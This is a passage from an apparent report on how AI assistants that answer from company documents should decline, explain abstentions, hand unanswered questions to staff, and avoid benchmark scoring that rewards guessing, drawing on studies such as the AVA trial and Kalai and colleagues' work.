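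The tool also comes with a fixed set of test questions, including some that it must decline. Developers rerun the set after each change, as they do with other software tests. This would catch a new model that is more willing to guess. A company would have to keep its set up to date, because once HR adds a rule on pay, the tool should answer a question it previously had to decline.

Walton's tool can also search private notes, but it never passes their text to the model. If the answer is in a private note, the user gets a pointer to its location. An HR department could use this to tell employees that it holds a relevant document without revealing the contents. It would need to choose those documents carefully, since a file name such as "Redundancy plan" reveals most of the confidential information.

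Labels can also apply to single claims. SciSpace's *Answer*, the developer documentation for its research assistant, describes answers in which each claim has a citation. If the model couldn't ground a claim, the citation names the model as the source, and the answer includes a count of such claims. A staff assistant built this way could include "Parental leave is usually unpaid" and mark it as coming from the model, not the handbook. This may suit a researcher who wants leads to follow up. But an employee might act on the sentence despite the mark because it looks like company policy, so a staff assistant is safer leaving it out.

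### AVA with 50 reports and with 4,000

The verifier in AVA, the World Bank's assistant, is a small model that compares each sentence of a draft with the retrieved passages and produces two scores.

- Coverage here is the share of the draft's claims that have direct support in the documents, not the share of questions answered.
- Agreement is how consistent independent sources are with one another.

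If a draft makes five claims and the passages support four, its coverage score is 80%. If two reports give different poverty rates for the same country and year, the agreement score falls even when every claim has a source. AVA abstains if either score is below its threshold, or if the evidence is too limited or contradictory for a full answer. Karnatak and colleagues trained the verifier on difficult examples, such as claims that are only partly supported or that generalise too far.

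The researchers call AVA's "I don't know" a reasoned abstention. It gives the reason for declining, suggests ways to reword the question, and offers related topics that the reports cover more fully.

Karnatak and colleagues compared AVA with Google's NotebookLM and with Perplexity, whose web search they switched off. Each system had the same 300 documents and the same 92 questions, a few of which were deliberately off-topic. AVA declined 11 questions (about 12%), including all the off-topic ones. NotebookLM declined about 3% and Perplexity none. When asked for a pizza recipe from the policy files, Perplexity wrote one and cited World Bank documents for the yeast and flour. The counts show that AVA declines more readily, but not whether the documents contained answers to some of the questions it declined.

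AVA's trial with real users began in May 2025, when the system could draw on about 50 reports and declined between 40% and 70% of queries. The team used the unanswered questions to guide an expansion of the collection, which grew to more than 4,000 reports on 9 July. The share of declined queries then dropped sharply and stayed below 10% until the trial ended in August.

The larger collection is by far the most likely cause of the drop in AVA's abstention rate, given the drop's timing. The team did not change the verification threshold, so a looser standard doesn't explain it, but the comparison has no control group, and new users kept joining. The lower rate doesn't establish that the additional answers were right. The evidence on their accuracy comes mainly from users. None of the 20 people interviewed reported a mismatch between a claim and its source, but they checked only some citations,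 usually when a claim was surprising or contained a number.

A company can use its log of declined questions to decide what to document. If a third of the abstentions concern pay during leave, adding a paragraph on that to the handbook will help more employees than any rewording of "I don't know".

### What AVA's users thought of abstention

Most interviewees approved of AVA's abstentions, particularly for work such as drafting policy. One said that "I don't know" was half the answer they were looking for, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another contrasted AVA with general chatbots that answer even when uncertain. Some took an abstention as a cue to rethink their question.

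Others saw abstention as a failure of the product. One interviewee said of repeated abstentions, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another found the phrase "I don't know" rude and would have preferred a suggestion beginning "do you mean". A third wanted AVA to ask for details such as the year, the mineral or the government agency when it had found information about the wrong region.

A few of these reactions, including some favourable ones, should worry a designer. The interviewee who saw a research gap may have been wrong, because AVA searches only World Bank reports and others may have studied the question. Another interviewee concluded from the abstentions that AVA does not fabricate. Abstentions show that the system sometimes catches weak evidence, but the verifier can still miss an unsupported claim, and this user may be less likely to check for one.

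One user described rewording a question until AVA answered it. This can help find the right passage if the first wording used the wrong term. But if the documents don't contain the answer, each attempt gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If the verifier lets through 10% of unsupported drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real errors on similar questions would tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably lower. A system could reduce the risk by recognising reworded questions and applying a stricter threshold to them.

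Users also proposed friendlier wording. One suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this", followed by an offer of other help. The offer is a good idea, but "still learning" is misleading in a system that answers from a fixed collection, because it implies that the system will be able to answer later.

Several people wanted AVA to refer them elsewhere when it couldn't help. Karnatak and colleagues propose that it explain why it is declining, recommend a type of tool rather than a specific product, and write a better prompt for the user to paste in. This would save the user some effort, but it could also send them to a system that makes up an answer, which the researchers acknowledge could hurt AVA's own reputation. Another chatbot would be a poor referral for a staff assistant to make, because it doesn't have the company's rules on pay.

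Karnatak and colleagues conclude that users saw abstention as a limitation while the collection was small and as caution once it was large. The interviews are consistent with this but can't establish it, because the 20 interviewees came from survey respondents who had agreed to a follow-up, and people who gave up on AVA in May were less likely to be among them.

### Did AVA save its users time?

In the randomised part of the trial, 2,212 registrants could use AVA at once and 552 went on a waiting list. In July, both groups estimated how many hours AI tools had saved them in the past week. Because the answers were ranges, such as 4–6 hours, the researchers analysed the low and high ends separately.

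The first analysis compared everyone offered access to AVA with everyone on the waiting list, whether or not they had used it. This intention-to-treat comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment because it doesn't depend on who chose to use the product. People with access reported saving 0.57 fewer hours at the low end and 0.78 fewer at the high end than people on the waiting list, and neither difference was statistically significant. The low-end estimate had a standard error of 0.42 hours, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 fewer hours saved to 0.25 more. Access also had no detectable effect on how many major outputs people completed.

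AVA may still have been useful. The question covered all AI tools, and people on the waiting list were free to use others. About 80% of those without AVA had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 24% of AVA's users. AVA may have replaced tools that save a similar amount of time. If so, its users gained page-level citations and a tool that could decline to answer, without a clear loss of time.

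The headline figure in the paper's abstract is more favourable: it links sustained use to 2.4–3.9 hours saved a week. It comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups changed between the first survey and the last. The groups here were people who used AVA in one session and people who came back. The regression results imply these averages:

| Hours saved by AI tools in the past week | First survey | Last survey | Change |
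|---|---|---|---|
| One session, low end | 4.9 | 2.2 | −2.8 |
| Several sessions, low end | 5.5 | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| One session, high end | 9.0 | 4.2 | −4.8 |
| Several sessions, high end | 9.7 | 8.1 | −1.5 |

Reported savings fell in both groups, but less among returning users. The declines differ by 1.84 hours at the low end and 3.27 at the high end, and both differences are significant only at the 10% level. The abstract's figures of 2.4 and 3.9 match the gaps between the groups in the last survey, which include the lead returning users already had in the first. People also chose whether to return, so those with more suitable work may have both returned and saved more time.

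Only 11% of people with access (243 of 2,212) and 22% of those on the waiting list (121 of 552) answered the last survey. Because these response rates are low and differ so much, the two sets of respondents may no longer be comparable. The survey also went out on 21 July, only 12 days after the collection grew. People who tried AVA when it was declining half their questions and then left would not have seen the better version.

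Of the 118 AVA users who gave their opinions in that survey, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy, and 89% said they would recommend it. But 73% of all AVA users never came back for another session, and people who answer a survey about a product are seldom the ones who abandoned it.

### Abstentions, false answers and satisfaction

An experiment can show abstentions to people who haven't chosen to use a system that abstains. Nahar and colleagues had two AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write true and false answers to 36 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and then checked the answers. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 questions. One group saw only answers, half of them false. The other four groups saw either two or four abstentions among the answers, with or without a reason. The message without a reason was "I am unable to answer that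 question." The reasons given were that the assistant had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

Participants preferred false answers to abstentions, even though they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale. Satisfaction averaged 3.38 in the group that saw only answers. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher on satisfaction than false ones, which puts false answers at roughly 3.0. Every version of the abstention message scored below 2.

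| Abstentions among 18 responses | Reason given | Satisfaction with the abstentions | Average over all 18, if answers stay at 3.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1.23 | 3.14 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.91 | 3.22 |
| 4 | No | 1.24 | 2.90 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.41 | 2.94 |

Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare. When they were frequent, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. The last column is calculated rather than measured, but it fits the one average that Nahar and colleagues report for a group with abstentions, which was 3.21 for two abstentions with reasons.

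By this arithmetic, cutting unexplained abstentions from four to two raises average satisfaction by 0.24 points, while explaining all four raises it by 0.04. An operator with unhappy users should therefore first check how many questions the system declines needlessly and what is missing from the documents. Enlarging AVA's document collection cut its abstention rate from far above the higher rate in this experiment (22%) to below the lower one (11%).

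The reasons given for abstaining in the experiment were weak. The researchers chose at random between two stock reasons, which didn't mention the subject of the question or describe anything the system had done. Participants couldn't reword a question, ask for the closest passages or get a partial answer. Some had probably seen other chatbots answer similar general questions easily, which would make an abstention look incompetent. An employee who learns that the handbook has no section on pay during parental leave has a better reason to accept the result. The experiment shows that one generic sentence achieves little, but it leaves open how well more useful designs would work.

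Participants gave single abstentions low ratings, but did not rate the assistant as a whole lower because of them. When they scored it on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness after the 18 questions, the five groups' scores did not differ significantly. An operator who looks only at thumbs-down ratings for individual responses could therefore overestimate how much abstentions hurt users' opinion of the product, and developers who train a model on such ratings could teach it to guess.

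Participants who had seen the assistant decline also did not rate its other answers as more accurate or more confident than participants who hadn't did. This conflicts with what AVA's interviewees said, but they had used a real product for their own work and could open its sources. The participants saw 18 unrelated responses in 15 minutes, so they had little chance to learn that the assistant declines for good reasons.

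Nahar and colleagues found that participants with a high need for closure, meaning a strong preference for definite answers over uncertainty, rated the assistant that always answered 0.41 points above the ones that sometimes declined. These participants were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for participants with a low need for closure. Relaxing the threshold for answering to please users with a high need for closure would give them more false answers, which they are less likely than others to notice.

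### Abstention and the user's own expertise

Besides satisfaction, it matters whether people follow the advice they get from a system that sometimes declines. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement, and analyzed data from 455 people.

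Each participant made eight decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. Every decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones, so the AI could disagree with a good choice and still give sound advice.

1. In the first two decisions, everyone received advice.
2. In the next four, one group saw "No advice available." on two decisions picked at random. The other group received advice every time, and on two of those decisions the AI recommended the good option that the participant hadn't chosen.
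3. In the last two, everyone received advice again. The researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended.

The abstentions were unrelated to the difficulty of the question, and all the advice was correct. The design therefore isolates how people react to an adviser that sometimes declines, but it can't show any benefit from avoiding wrong advice.

The researchers split participants by how they rated their own financial skill, and called the top quarter or so experts.

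| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted | −5.3 points |

The two effects differed by a statistically significant amount. The fall among everyone else was not significant in the main model, so the study provides no firm evidence that occasional abstention puts ordinary users off. The two effects almost cancel out when weighted by group size, so a company that tested abstention on all its users together could conclude that it affected no one.

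Abstention seems to have kept experts from becoming less likely to accept advice when their first choice was a bad one. Before the abstentions began, experts in the two groups accepted advice in these cases at similar rates (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% in the group that saw abstentions and 41% in the group that always received advice. The comparison covers only 182 decisions, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

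Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. They argue that confident people have to weigh every recommendation against their own judgement, and after a while they stop doing so. Experts who saw abstentions reported less effort (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), and nobody else's rating changed. But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. They also measured effort after the decisions were over, so accepting more advice may have made people remember the task as easier.

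Another possible explanation is that the abstentions helped mainly by removing pointless advice. When one group saw an abstention, the comparison group sometimes saw advice to swap one good option for another, which may have irritated confident people and led them to ignore later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues did not find that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few experts in each group, they could easily have missed a modest link.

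Participants also knew about the policy in advance. The instructions said that the AI was deliberately selective and would give advice when it was likely to help. The researchers had tested this wording on 360 other people for clarity and credibility. The message "No advice available." was as bare as any in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but participants had already read an explanation. A staff assistant could similarly explain its policy on its opening screen: "I answer only from the handbook, and I'll tell you when it doesn't help." This would avoid repeating the explanation after every abstention, although neither study compared the two approaches.

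The finance result may not carry over fully to questions about documents. Someone choosing a credit card can decide without advice, and a confident person may be glad to, but an employee who doesn't know whether their leave is paid can't work out the answer by reasoning. HR staff who consult the assistant while answering other people's questions would be the users most like Wolczynski and colleagues' experts. They often have a view already, and they may keep using a tool that interrupts them less.

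Accepting more advice helps users only if the advice is good. In an exploratory analysis, experts who had seen the system abstain chose one of the good options more often. This follows fairly directly from their accepting more advice, because the advice was always correct. A real assistant makes mistakes, and users who have become more receptive may accept those too.

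## Passing unanswered questions to a person

An employee who learns that the handbook doesn't cover pay during parental leave still needs an answer, and someone in HR probably has it. A handoff gets the question to that person without making the employee start again. Handoffs take staff time, so the operator has to decide which questions to pass on and how many its staff can handle.

### From the trigger to the reply

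1. Something triggers the handoff, such as a draft that fails its evidence check or an employee who asks for a person.
2. The system chooses a recipient. Questions about payslips might go to payroll and questions about contracts to HR.
3. It passes on the question, the passages it found and its reason for declining.
4. It tells the employee when to expect a reply.
5. Once the person has answered, someone decides whether the answer belongs in the handbook.

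Perrott, in *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, describes how Fin, Intercom's customer support assistant, handles the first two steps. By default, Fin hands over immediately when a customer clearly asks for a person. It offers to hand over when a customer is upset or repeats themselves across three turns. These triggers depend on how the customer behaves, so a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer sets off none of them. A grounded assistant therefore also needs a trigger based on the evidence.

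If an assistant offers to transfer customers to a person too readily, the support queue fills up. Perrott warns that most customers accept the offer even when Fin could have resolved the issue. Intercom also has a financial reason to discourage escalations, since it doesn't count them as billable resolutions. Fin doesn't offer a transfer if the operator has no staff to take it.

The operator sets up separately who receives each escalation, for example by sending each type to a different team. The recipient can also work outside support. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from a chat application, after which Fin continues the task.

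Intercom's *AI-Human Collaboration* warns that escalating without a plan gives staff the work without the context. By default, Fin writes a summary of the conversation as an internal note. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, developers can add up to 10,000 characters of background that the customer never sees. For a grounded assistant, the note should include the evidence itself, since a summary written by a model can contain errors.

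| Part of the note | For the parental leave question |
|---|---|
| The question, in the employee's words | "How many weeks of parental leave can I take this year, and will I be paid?" |
| What the assistant already answered | Up to four weeks this year for each child |
| Passages found, with links | Paragraph 7.2, on the length of parental leave |
| Reason for declining | The search found nothing about pay during parental leave |
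| What it searched | The current employee handbook, but not individual contracts |

The last row saves HR from repeating the same search and suggests looking at the contract.

The assistant should base its promised response time on the length of the queue and how quickly HR answers questions. If 40 questions are waiting and HR answers 80 a day, a new question will take about half a working day, so the assistant can say "by this time tomorrow" with some margin. If it only says "Someone will be in touch soon", the employee won't know when to follow up.

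### Who signs off

| Workflow | What prompts a review | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support with Fin | A customer's request, or a rule the operator wrote | The staff member who takes over or approves the step |
| Breast screening in Germany | Either of two radiologists finds a mammogram suspicious | A consensus conference of at least those two and a head radiologist |
| Legal research for a US federal court | A citation or legal point the research tool can't confirm | The lawyer who signs the filing |

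*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German arrangement, in which the screening programme recalls a woman for further tests if the suspicion persists after the conference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a study that added software to a similar process. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. The software could add a case to the consensus meeting by giving it a risk score of 10, but it couldn't remove a case that a radiologist had flagged.

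Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A law librarian may find a decision that an AI tool missed, but the lawyer remains responsible for how the filing uses it. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* penalized the lawyers for this reason.

A support assistant can also keep handling the conversation while a person checks the answer. Under Fin's "Ask for input" setting, Fin shows a staff member its draft and what it needs from them, then sends the final reply itself. An assistant for employees could use this for routine questions about leave, and hand disputes or dismissals over to HR entirely.

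### When the person is more likely to be right

An uncertain assistant shouldn't automatically pass a question to a person, who may be even less likely to know the answer. Research on learning to defer takes this into account. Designers of these systems usually model how well the human expert performs, whereas with plain abstention they consider only the machine. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this research to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

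Chow's rule, with p the chance that the draft is right and L the cost of a wrong answer, needs one more term: q, the chance that the person's answer would be right. Passing a question on costs c in staff time and waiting, plus (1 − q)L for the person's own errors, while showing the draft still costs (1 − p)L. The system should pass the question on when:

q − p > c/L

With L at 100 and c at 5, HR has to be more than five percentage points likelier to be right.

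| Question | Assistant right | HR right | Cost of answering | Cost of passing to HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is parental leave paid, when the handbook doesn't mention it? | 70% | 95% | 30 | 10 |
| How does leave affect my tax while I work abroad? | 60% | 55% | 40 | 50 |
| Does the exception my manager agreed last year still apply? | 90% | 99% | 10 | 6 |

A system that forwarded every question whose draft was less than 80% likely to be right would send HR the first two questions and answer the third itself. The rule instead sends HR the first and third. HR is a worse choice than the assistant for the tax question, but the assistant's draft has a 40% chance of being wrong and shouldn't be shown either, so the system needs someone else to send the question to. A tax adviser who is right 95% of the time would bring the total down to 20, even if consulting one costs 15. *Mastering Multiple-Expert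 Routing* (2025) develops the theory of choosing among several experts and leaves more extensive real-world testing to future work.

This also corrects the cost-based threshold used earlier, which was calculated as if HR were always right. If HR is wrong 5% of the time, abstaining costs 10 instead of 5, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

In practice, p and q have to come from records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that learns them for medical images. It needs three things for each past case, and typically a few hundred cases:

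- the AI model's confidence score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's reading of the image
- the truth, established by a biopsy or other follow-up

CoDoC learns which of the model's scores mark cases where a clinician tends to do better than the model. It accepts the model's reading when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a clinician. On a set of British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical workflow without missing more cancers. In simulations, clinicians read only a third as many cases.

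More recent studies of liver disease had similar results. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of sharing liver cancer screening work, and the best one reduced the workload by 54.5%.

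An HR department could build similar records from old questions, but it would need to check the answers independently. If it treated its own replies as correct, q would come out at 100% and the system would pass far too many questions to HR.

### What the reviewer should see

CoDoC's tests used historical readings by clinicians who hadn't received the case from an AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked whether people perform differently when they know that an AI has declined. Participants had to spot animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system sent a photograph to a person when the model's score fell between two cut-offs. The researchers chose these to maximise accuracy while limiting how many photographs people had to check. They estimated that checking 1% of the photographs would take at most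 about three hours of human work a month.

They then showed 80 of these difficult photographs to 198 people recruited online. With each photograph, participants saw a message that the AI had deferred, the prediction it had withheld, both or neither.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% |

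The right-hand column follows from the averages the researchers report. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, perhaps because they concentrated harder, though Bondi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy on average. Without the deferral notice, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1, because people tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right even when they hadn't seen its prediction.

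The researchers had picked photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Across all the photographs it passed to a person, it was right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, the harm from showing its prediction without the notice would shrink from about 1.8 points to 0.7.

Accuracy of around 60% is also far below the 96% or so that individual volunteers achieved on the same task across the whole collection. The participants were different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the questions an AI passes on tend to be hard for people too. An operator should therefore measure q on those questions, not on HR's work in general.

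Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition, so it could withhold one and show the others. In place of a withheld prediction, clinicians read that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or the system withheld its prediction:

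| | No AI | AI predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the rise in unneeded treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but many still seem to have taken it to mean that, or to have concentrated on the conditions the AI did mention. Clinicians new to AI tools missed treatments 13 percentage points more often than without AI, and experienced users two points more often, though the researchers treat the comparison between the two groups as exploratory. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison with that baseline.

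A partial answer could cause the same problem in HR. If the note gives the number of weeks with a citation and leaves pay blank, a busy HR officer may confirm the weeks and overlook the pay. Putting the unanswered part first, with an empty field that the officer has to fill in, would make it harder to overlook.

Hiding the assistant's draft permanently may go too far. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a large experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) on predicting risk before criminal trials. People did better when the system showed its score only if it was likely to be more accurate than their own first estimate than when it always showed the score. But a system that follows the deferral rule passes a question to a person because the person is more likely to be right, so its draft will usually fail that test. A sensible design would show the HR officer the question and the source passages,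 let them answer, and only then reveal the draft. The third-reader study did much the same with mammograms. Fin's "Ask for input" shows the draft immediately, which is quicker but risks steering the reviewer towards the assistant's mistake.

### Fifteen shifts a day

Suppose a large operator's assistant receives 10,000 questions a day and passes 12% of them to staff, who spend six minutes on each. Those 1,200 questions take 120 staff hours, or fifteen eight-hour shifts, with no allowance for breaks, sickness or busier days. If staff can spend 85% of their shift on these questions, the operator needs about 18 people a day.

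Now suppose only 12 full shifts are available. Staff answer 960 questions a day and 240 are left over.

| End of working day | Questions waiting | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | A quarter of a day |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1¼ days |
| 10 | 2,400 | 2½ days |
| 20 | 4,800 | 5 days |

Returning to 15 shifts would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it. With 18 full shifts, staff would clear 240 old questions a day and need another 20 working days to catch up.

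A manager could instead keep up by cutting the time per question to 4.8 minutes. If rushing raised the staff's error rate from 5% to 10%, they would give 120 wrong answers a day, up from 60. The higher error rate is an assumption. Research on deferral tends to assume a fixed error rate for the reviewer instead of measuring how it changes under pressure.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the AI answers a question from a patient's record and states its confidence. A person reviews the low-confidence audits. The researchers assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and asked how much review each system needs to reach 76% reliability overall.

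| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Audits sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Over 10,000 cases, at six minutes per review, the difference in review time would be 96 hours, or 12 shifts. Some of this difference may arise because each system's confidence scores allow only a few thresholds, so its exact size could change at another target. Sonnet 5's setup would still pass if hurried reviewers dropped to 80% accuracy, but GPT-5.4's would fail. No setup in the study can exceed 90% reliability, because the reviewers are at most 90% reliable.

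The system can also pass on fewer questions when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay that each new question causes for others in the cost of passing it on. With the same costs as before and a reviewer who is always right, the threshold is 95% when the queue is empty and falls to 80% when a long queue adds 15 in delay costs.

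Their model can only answer a question or pass it to a person, so users get riskier answers at busy times. A grounded assistant can also decline without passing the question on, show the passages it found and state the current wait for a person. For a question about redundancy pay, that is surely better than showing a draft answer it would have withheld at a quieter time.

Passing on fewer questions also gives the system less feedback, because it learns whether a draft was right only when a person reviews it. If a few lucky results make it overconfident about some type of question, it may stop passing those on and never get the reviews that would correct it. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. An operator could also send staff a random 1% of the questions the assistant answered,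 which in this example is 88 a day, or just over one extra shift.

Time limits need particular care when staff fall behind. With "Ask for input", the operator can have Fin wait indefinitely or send its original draft after a set time. If the operator sets a time limit, the 240 questions a day that nobody reaches could all receive unreviewed drafts, even though a rule had flagged them for review. When the limit expires, a staff assistant should keep the draft hidden, tell the employee about the delay and try another recipient.

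### Putting the answer back into the documents

If HR replies that the first week of parental leave is on full pay, the next employee to ask should get that answer from the assistant. *Generating Knowledge Center Content from Customer Service Conversations* (Zihna, 2025) describes Intercom's attempts to automate this step. The first version drafted a short question and answer from a conversation and asked the support agent to approve it before closing the case. By July 2024, agents were accepting only 12% of these drafts. They saw too many, including duplicates and answers that applied to a single customer, and they often lacked the time or expertise to decide what should become permanent.

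Better filters raised the acceptance rate to 28%. Intercom then redesigned the process:

1. The system extracts questions and answers from conversations that staff resolved, and discards those that existing articles already cover.
2. It groups similar questions and waits until a group is large enough or growing quickly.
3. It drafts a new article, or an edit to an existing one, using information that several conversations confirm.
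4. A specialist who maintains the documents accepts, edits or rejects the draft.

Specialists accepted about 60% of these drafts in the first month, though an accepted draft can still be wrong. Intercom estimates that the drafts raised the share of conversations Fin resolved by 1.2 percentage points. Several things changed at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of moving the decision to specialists.

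Waiting for repeated questions works less well for a small company. Zihna notes that businesses with fewer than 500 conversations a month get fewer suggestions, and an HR department might hear a given question only twice a year. Such a department could instead review every answer that filled a gap. Someone also needs to read the suggestions promptly, because they expire after four weeks, according to Sher in *Use AI-powered content recommendations to improve Fin*.

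Conversations can agree on an answer that is wrong. If everyone in HR still tells new employees that they need a year's service to qualify for parental leave, the system will find many conversations supporting a rule that ended in April 2026. The person responsible for the leave policy should check each addition against the current law and record the date and the employees it covers. HR should also leave out anything specific to one person's contract.

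This work can quickly save more time than it takes. Intercom estimates that reviewing AI-written suggestions takes an average of one hour a week, and acting on suggestions from staff takes another five. A new handbook paragraph that let the assistant answer a third of the 1,200 questions passed to staff each day would save 40 staff hours a day.

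## How benchmarks, user ratings and prices penalize abstention

Developers compare models by benchmark scores and train them partly on what people prefer, and many vendors charge for each question their product closes without human help. Benchmarks, preferences and fees can all reward a wrong answer more than an abstention, so a team that optimizes for them will tend to build a system that guesses.

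### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is more than abstaining scores even when p is 1%. In the preprint of their *Nature* paper, which OpenAI released in 2025, Kalai and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that never hallucinates with one that differs only in guessing whenever it is unsure. The guessing model would score higher on almost every popular test.

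Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale, gave any credit for "I don't know". An abstention would probably get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but a model that got every answer wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect calibration score.

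They also repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5 mini at default settings, first with the question alone and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

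o4-mini has the higher accuracy in the first comparison and the lower accuracy in the second. The instruction made GPT-5 mini answer another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. The model had been declining questions it would mostly have answered wrongly, and accuracy scoring had counted that against it.

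### A penalty for any threshold

Suppose a benchmark should reward answering only when the model's chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2 and should decline.

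Other scoring rules can create the same incentive. Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error leads to the same threshold, and Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main test because it is easier to explain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for an error, and uses this score in both training and evaluation.

A small penalty for errors reverses the SimpleQA ranking. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L, when each is given the question alone. The scores are equal when L is about 0.08, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right one does good should prefer GPT-5 mini.

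No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this with four leading models of late 2025 and a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Each cell below shows the score without this method and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
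|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would drop the method, although it reduced errors in all four models. The middle column is weaker evidence for open rubrics than it seems, because the researchers used a different method there. Declining makes no sense when the instruction is to guess, so they used a method that picks the better of two answers instead.

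### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

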